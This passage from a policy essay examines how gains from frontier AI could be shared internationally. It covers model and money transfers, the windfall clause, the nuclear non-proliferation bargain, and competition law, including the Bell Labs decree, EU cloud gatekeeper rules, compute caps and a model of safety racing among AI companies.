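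Belfield describes a compromise in which the developer transfers the model to a licensed organisation in the recipient country, and that organisation sells access locally. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or retrained it for dangerous purposes. The recipient's government could seize the model in a dispute and keep it running, so the provider would have less leverage than with an API. The provider would also have to trust one more organisation to protect the model from theft.

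### A small share of a very large economy

Money is more flexible than chips or access to a model, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Governments could tax AI companies to fund more foreign aid, or set up a global fund that pays grants or holds shares in AI companies. They would have to choose between paying other governments, which risks corruption in some countries, and paying people directly, which lets outsiders decide how to distribute resources within a country.

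If the leader's output were a hundred times the follower's, as in Sytsma's most extreme runs, even a small transfer would greatly increase the follower's income. In the table, the follower's original output is 1.

| Share the leader gives | Leader's remaining income | Follower's income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 1% | 99 | 2 | 50 to 1 |
| 5% | 95 | 6 | 16 to 1 |
| 10% | 90 | 11 | 8 to 1 |

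The leader could double the follower's income by giving it 1% of the leader's output. At 5%, the follower's income would be six times what it was, but the leader's would still be about 16 times larger. The leader would also still own the AI, factories and chips that produced the money, and the follower could buy its own only if someone would sell them. Giving 20 such countries 1% each would take a fifth of the leader's output.

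The follower should ask for a percentage rather than a fixed sum. If the leader's output doubled every year, a fixed payment that started at 1% of that output would equal only 0.03% of it after five years. A percentage would still give the leader leverage, because a country that got half its income from the leader would have strong reason not to offend it. A one-off endowment would be safer, provided the follower kept the assets where the leader couldn't freeze them. At a 5% return, an endowment worth a fifth of the leader's current annual output would yield 1% of that output each year.

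The leader might not make a transfer even if it could easily afford one. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. If the leader's economy were a hundred times the size of a follower's, 0.7% of its income would equal 70% of the follower's output. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a worst case in which an AGI economy no longer needs poorer countries' workers or customers. These countries would then have little to bargain with and would depend largely on the leader's generosity.

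### The windfall clause

Companies could promise to share extreme profits before they know whether they will earn any. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract that works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher profits. The brackets depend on profit as a share of world output.

| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
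|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It would pay nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.4 trillion and 20% on the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

Signing early would be cheap because such profits are unlikely and far off. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning this much every year from 2060, the promise would cost it about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) consider whether the clause could also reduce the pressure on companies to release AI before it is safe. They point out that companies need a reason to sign and must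 believe the others will pay.

Once the profits arrived, a company would have a huge incentive to escape the clause. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to get out of it for one year. The $10 trillion figure fits a clause that takes nearly all profit above $1 trillion. Under O'Keefe's brackets, with the same world output of $268 trillion, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, which is still far more than any legal dispute has cost.

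A company might also split itself up on paper to fall into lower brackets. Ten companies that each earned $500 billion would together owe only $23 billion, about a twentieth of what one company with the same total profit would owe. Even without evasion, a country whose lead was spread across several competing companies might owe the rest of the world very little.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the danger of evasion and think careful drafting could solve only part of the problem. Courts might not solve the rest because they might award too little for a breach, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. One reason is that judges may be bad at estimating the chance of a windfall, so the paper recommends that the contract leave this estimate to experts chosen in advance.

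The company's government could also keep the money at home. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause could excuse a company from paying if its taxes and donations together became too high. A government could then raise taxes until little was left for foreigners.

OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt such promises. The company originally capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, long before it had any windfall, it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of them. That stake could become extremely valuable, but the nonprofit no longer has a claim to all returns above a cap.

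### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known agreement to give countries access to a technology in return for restraint in how they use it. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they gained the right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

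Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is probably not the only cause of the limited spread, since American military protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own weapons.

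The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. All five still have nuclear weapons, and Dennis and colleagues note that the inequality between countries with and without them is increasingly contentious. Access to civilian technology has also depended on politics. India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, and supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict exports. In 2008, the group allowed nuclear trade with India, which got much of the access without joining the treaty or accepting the same restraint.

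Followers would give up more under a similar treaty for AI. Japan and West Germany could become rich without nuclear weapons, but a country that gave up developing AGI might be giving up its main source of future growth. The access to models it got in return would have to be very good and hard to withdraw.

Countries that lose their supply of reactor fuel have some protection, because reactors typically run for one to two years before they need more, whereas a developer can cut off an API at once. Since 2019, the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails. An AI treaty could copy this by having a neutral organisation keep a recent model and enough chips to run it. The reserve would need frequent updates, and the leader would have to let the model out of its sole control.

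### What governments have promised

Governments have so far promised very little compared with what the leading companies spend. The first three figures come from Dennis and colleagues.

| Initiative | Amount | Type of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| US Export-Import Bank, 2020–2023 | Nearly $8 million | Approved finance for buying American AI |
| Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, 2023 | About $100 million | Funding for AI development in Africa |
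| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Pledge for training and access |
| UN Global Fund on AI, 2026 | $3 billion | Target |

Only the bank's figure refers to approved finance for purchases, and it is by far the smallest. Companies have delivered much more through their ordinary business. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. They can keep those copies, but a company that publishes weights for commercial reasons can stop publishing new ones.

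At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable compute in developing countries, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In the speech, published by the United Nations, he said the target was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, the fund would give each about $23 million, enough for roughly 700 of Nvidia's H100 chips if spent entirely on them. Japan's Noetra project plans to use nearly 40 times as many chips.

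Guterres' earlier report on financing lists only voluntary sources, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. They include bonds backed by donors' future pledges, and debt forgiveness for countries that spend the savings on AI skills. In July 2026, he was still preparing recommendations for the fund, and more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN training network (Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*).

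That month, delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The two chairs' summary calls for "capacity, not access alone" (quoted in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, wanted "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026). Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder. The next session is in May 2027.

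China has moved faster by dealing with countries directly. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. Competition between China and the United States could bring poorer countries better offers, but only while both still want their support. If one of the two pulled far ahead, it would have less reason to make such offers.

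Researchers have proposed more comprehensive schemes. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford AI Governance Initiative, December 2025) combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Both schemes depend on the leading states agreeing to take part.

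Experience in other fields gives little reason to expect benefit sharing to shift power. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that developing countries have let foreign scientists use their genetic resources but usually haven't received the resulting products, such as those for fighting pandemics. It suggests that countries with something to withhold should lead the bargaining. India, for example, could withhold access to its market, which is OpenAI's second largest.

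### The security objection

The main objection to wide access is that powerful AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Nobody can recall downloaded model weights if they turn out to be dangerous. Sharing chips and expertise could also create more competitors at the frontier, and each might cut back on safety testing to keep up. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could in some cases outweigh the benefits.

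One reply is to share things that are hard to misuse, such as money, internet connections, or specialised AI for farming and medicine. Another is to provide powerful models only through an API, where the developer can block dangerous requests and watch for misuse. Some sharing could also make everyone safer. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, and it could similarly share AI that finds and repairs security flaws.

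Withholding a model also achieves less if a similar one is already available. Because open-weight models are close behind closed ones in cyber skills, a leader that refused access would usually delay misuse by only a few months. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair their systems, and it would be longer if followers fell further behind.

The safest ways to share a powerful model also leave the provider with the most control. A provider that offers access through an API can cut off a terrorist, but it can also cut off a hospital in a country that has displeased its government. Chips with built-in controls might separate the power to prevent dangerous uses from the power to deny access. Engineers could design the chips to block very large training runs without letting the provider switch them off, and a treaty could allow limits on training runs but forbid off switches.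 Dennis and colleagues caution that such hardware needs much more research.

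## Competition law and limits on concentration

A hospital that can choose between five AI providers has less to fear from any one of them. Governments use competition law to preserve such choice. They ban agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit supply, stop dominant companies from abusing their position, and block some mergers.

Competition law applies to companies, and no competition authority has power over a state. A country could therefore produce 90% of world output, and its government could refuse to export AI, without breaking competition law. Competition law could still matter because companies build the frontier models, and it can achieve more the more freedom those companies have. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) argues that the nation-state is no longer the primary actor in great-power competition and that private firms are already pursuing global power.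 One reason to doubt this is that Anthropic obeyed the American order of June 2026 the same evening.

### How competition divides the gains from trade

Suppose five countries want to buy AI from companies in the leading country. The AI is worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 units a year to them, respectively, and serving each country costs 10.

| Sellers | Price | Countries that buy | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain |
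|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing firms | 10 | 5 | 0 | 250 |
| One firm with a single price | 60 | 3 | 150 | 60 |
| One firm with a price for each country | 20 to 100 | 5 | 250 | 0 |

Competing firms undercut each other until the price is close to the cost, so buyers get nearly all the gain. A monopolist that charges every country the same price earns the most by charging 60, which shuts out two of the five countries. If it can negotiate with each country separately, it supplies all five and keeps almost all the gain. A monopolist with its government's support might well manage this.

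In practice, developers also have to recover the cost of training, so prices would stay above 10. Competition between developers would lower prices less if chips were scarce. If the leader had only enough compute to serve three countries, the price would be between 40 and 60 however many developers there were, and the owners of the chips would keep most of the profit.

Rival firms also help spread technology. An AI company that made no robots would lose little by helping a German factory copy another company's robots, and the leading government would find it harder to police several companies than one.

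A 1982 statute limits the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, so that it does not cover most conduct that harms only foreign customers. American AI companies might therefore be able to agree on the prices they charge abroad without breaking American law, and foreign buyers would have to rely on their own countries' authorities for protection.

### What authorities could require

Merger control can keep the number of competitors from falling. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying the British chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase in 2022. Partnerships are harder to control. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review, although Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Merger control also can't stop a company from becoming a monopolist by building much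 better AI than anyone else, which might happen in an intelligence explosion.

An authority could go further and forbid any company from combining chip design, cloud services and AI models. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents out computing power and builds the Gemini models. A cloud company with its own model has a reason to offer rival developers worse terms. Separation would remove that reason, but the same government would still have authority over the separate companies.

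A duty to supply requires a dominant company to serve customers on fair and equal terms. Interoperability rules require products to work together, so customers can switch models without rebuilding their software. Being able to switch weakens a threat to cut off access, but only if another model is nearly as good.

Compulsory licensing can create new competitors. It requires a company to let others use its technology, either free or for a regulated fee.

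### The Bell Labs decree

In 1949, the US government sued to break up the Bell System, which dominated the American telephone industry. The two sides settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. Many of the patents came from its research arm, Bell Labs, and 58% had their main use outside telecommunications.

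Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured the decree's effect on later innovation by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Citations might have risen anyway, so the published version of the study, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), uses closely matched patents from outside Bell as a control group. The decree raised citations by 17%, or about 1,000, in the first five years. More than two-thirds of the increase came from young and small companies and individual inventors.

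Almost none of it came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell still owned the local telephone companies and Western Electric, which made their equipment. The telephone companies refused to connect telephones from any other manufacturer, so competitors could use Bell's inventions but had hardly anyone to sell to.

A company with a free licence for a frontier model would still depend on the model's owner if the owner also controlled the chips and cloud services needed to run it. Licensing would probably work better if the owner also had to separate its model business from its chip and cloud businesses, or had a duty to supply chips and cloud services to licensees.

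AI would also be harder to license. A patent describes an invention publicly, so the decree only had to remove the legal barrier to using it. AI developers keep their weights and training methods secret, so an authority would have to make them hand these over, and do so again for each new model.

Foreign companies also benefited from Bell's technology. Sony made its first transistor radios under a licence from Western Electric. Watzinger and colleagues quote two economists who thought Bell's licensing policy had created wealth at home and abroad "possibly far exceeding the Marshall plan". That is a guess, but it suggests how much other countries could gain if the leading state's courts required its companies to license their technology. But a court could limit the licences to domestic companies.

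### Reaching companies in other countries

Competition authorities can apply their rules to foreign companies that sell in their markets. The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first gatekeepers in cloud computing (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

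The decision took more than a year. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper by passing thresholds that include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mainly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count, so the Commission had to investigate the companies' importance instead (Kirkwood, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, 2026). AWS has about 28% of the world cloud market and Azure 21%. The Commission found that proprietary technology makes it hard to switch providers, and that heavy investment in AI reinforces this (The Brussels Times, *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns*, 2026).

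Within six months, both companies must let customers transfer their data continuously and switch between software services on their clouds. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. Kirkwood points out that few of the act's other rules suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the act is the right tool.

These duties will make it easier for a European hospital to leave Azure, but the hospital might well move to Google. Large American providers had 65% of the European cloud market in 2024, and European providers had 15%. If the US government ordered every American provider to stop serving Europe, fining the providers would not restore the service.

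Other competition authorities have acted too. In July 2025, the British authority recommended investigating AWS and Microsoft under powers similar to the EU's. In September 2025, the Chinese authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law after buying the networking company Mellanox. In December 2025, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that could keep rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

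A competition authority's power over a foreign company depends on the size of its market. If a country provides 1% of a company's revenue, a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue equals ten years of the company's sales there, so the company would probably leave. If the EU provided 25%, the same fine would equal about five months of sales there, and the company might pay it and remain in the market. But if the company sold AGI that Europe could not replace, its departure could hurt Europe more than the fine hurt the company.

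### Limits on a country's share

Hardly anyone has proposed competition rules for states that lead in AI. The closest proposals are to spread data centres across democratic countries and to keep half of a joint project's compute outside the United States, but neither would give an authority the power to limit a country's share.

In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have protected the leader's share of AI compute. Large American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

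Suppose a treaty instead barred any country from having more than half of the world's compute. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in large clusters in 2025. If it stopped adding chips while everyone else doubled theirs each year, its share would fall to half in about 19 months. It could comply much sooner by moving a third of its chips abroad, but American companies would still own them, so the treaty would have to specify whether to count chips by owner or by location.

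Sytsma's equations give some idea of the effect of such a cap. If two blocs had equal hardware, the leader could no longer learn faster by running more AI, so neither the development flywheel nor hardware reinvestment could widen its technology lead. The lead would fade as the follower copied the leader's technology. But if AI progress reinforced itself (a positive λx), the lead would keep growing despite the cap.

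Supplier countries could limit exclusive supply contracts without the leader's consent. Suppose American companies signed five-year contracts for 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Even a follower with plenty of money would then have to compete for the remaining 10%. South Korea could forbid its manufacturers to promise more than half of their output to buyers from one country. This limit might cost the manufacturers sales, and it could delay new factories, because long contracts help to finance construction. The United States might also retaliate.

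Attempts to write worldwide competition rules have failed. Grollier (2017), in *Competition Policy and the WTO*, traces the interest in such rules to the fact that national authorities struggle to deal with harmful practices that originate abroad. The first attempt was the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* (1948). It would have required members to stop private and state-owned companies from harming trade by restraining competition, limiting access to markets or fostering monopoly. The practices it covered included agreements to prevent the use of a technology.

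A country could have complained to the new organisation, which would have investigated, held hearings and published its decision. But the organisation could only have recommended remedies and asked governments to act. Complaints about services such as telecommunications had a weaker procedure, under which a government had to give them "sympathetic consideration". AI sold over the internet might have fallen under this procedure. The rules on business practices dealt with companies' conduct, so they would probably not have covered a government's own ban on exporting AI.

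The charter never took effect. No country deposited a formal acceptance, according to the United Nations' record of the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, attributes the failure mainly to opposition within the United States, which led President Truman's administration to stop seeking approval from Congress by the end of 1950. The World Trade Organization took up competition policy in 1996, but its members could not agree in 2003 to start negotiations and dropped the subject the next year, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *WTO and competition policy*.

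### National champions

The leading country's competition authorities have the most power over the leading AI companies, but their government may not want them to use it. During the Bell lawsuit, the Defense Department opposed a break-up because it relied on Bell for military work, and the government settled for patent licences and limits on Bell's business. Bell stayed whole until a later lawsuit broke it up in 1984.

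A government in a race for AGI would have an even stronger reason to protect its best company, especially if a merger would put more compute behind a single project. Its country could also gain from higher export prices. In the example with five buyers, competition leaves the leading country with no profit, whereas a monopolist that negotiates with each buyer earns 250. A government that cared only about its own citizens would want its companies to compete for domestic customers but act as a cartel when selling abroad.

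### Competition and caution

Competition could also make AI companies less careful. In a model of AI developers in one country, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has each company choose how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, but a company that moves faster has a better chance of winning the market. Each of N companies accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

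Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each company counts only 1/N of the danger it adds. The second grows with N because there are more rivals to take the prize from. The threshold is 5.0% for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If the companies chose one pace together, the threshold would be 0.25%.

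The table shows the results for the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three with a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

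The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that three companies would spend half their compute on research, so these figures are not forecasts. If the chance for three companies is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%.

The model also represents the break-up of a company poorly, because each company added to the model has a full supply of compute, whereas a break-up would divide the existing supply. With the model's parameter values, halving a company's research compute slows its progress by about 29% at any given level of capability, which would offset some of the extra pressure to race.

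Compulsory licensing might even slow the race. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In reality, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they did publish. Publication could also help people misuse AI, a danger the model leaves out.

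Companies that coordinate to slow AI development may break competition law. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to do this, which could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Dario Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint uses both statements as evidence but does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

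*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that even an unfounded fear of antitrust lawsuits could discourage cooperation on safety. But *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. One expert warns that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Foreign customers have particular reason to worry, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree on export prices or on which countries to serve.

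A government could avoid much of this conflict by setting the pace of development itself, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other and could still compete on price. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. If just one of three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 57%. A national law would bind all three, but not their competitors in China.
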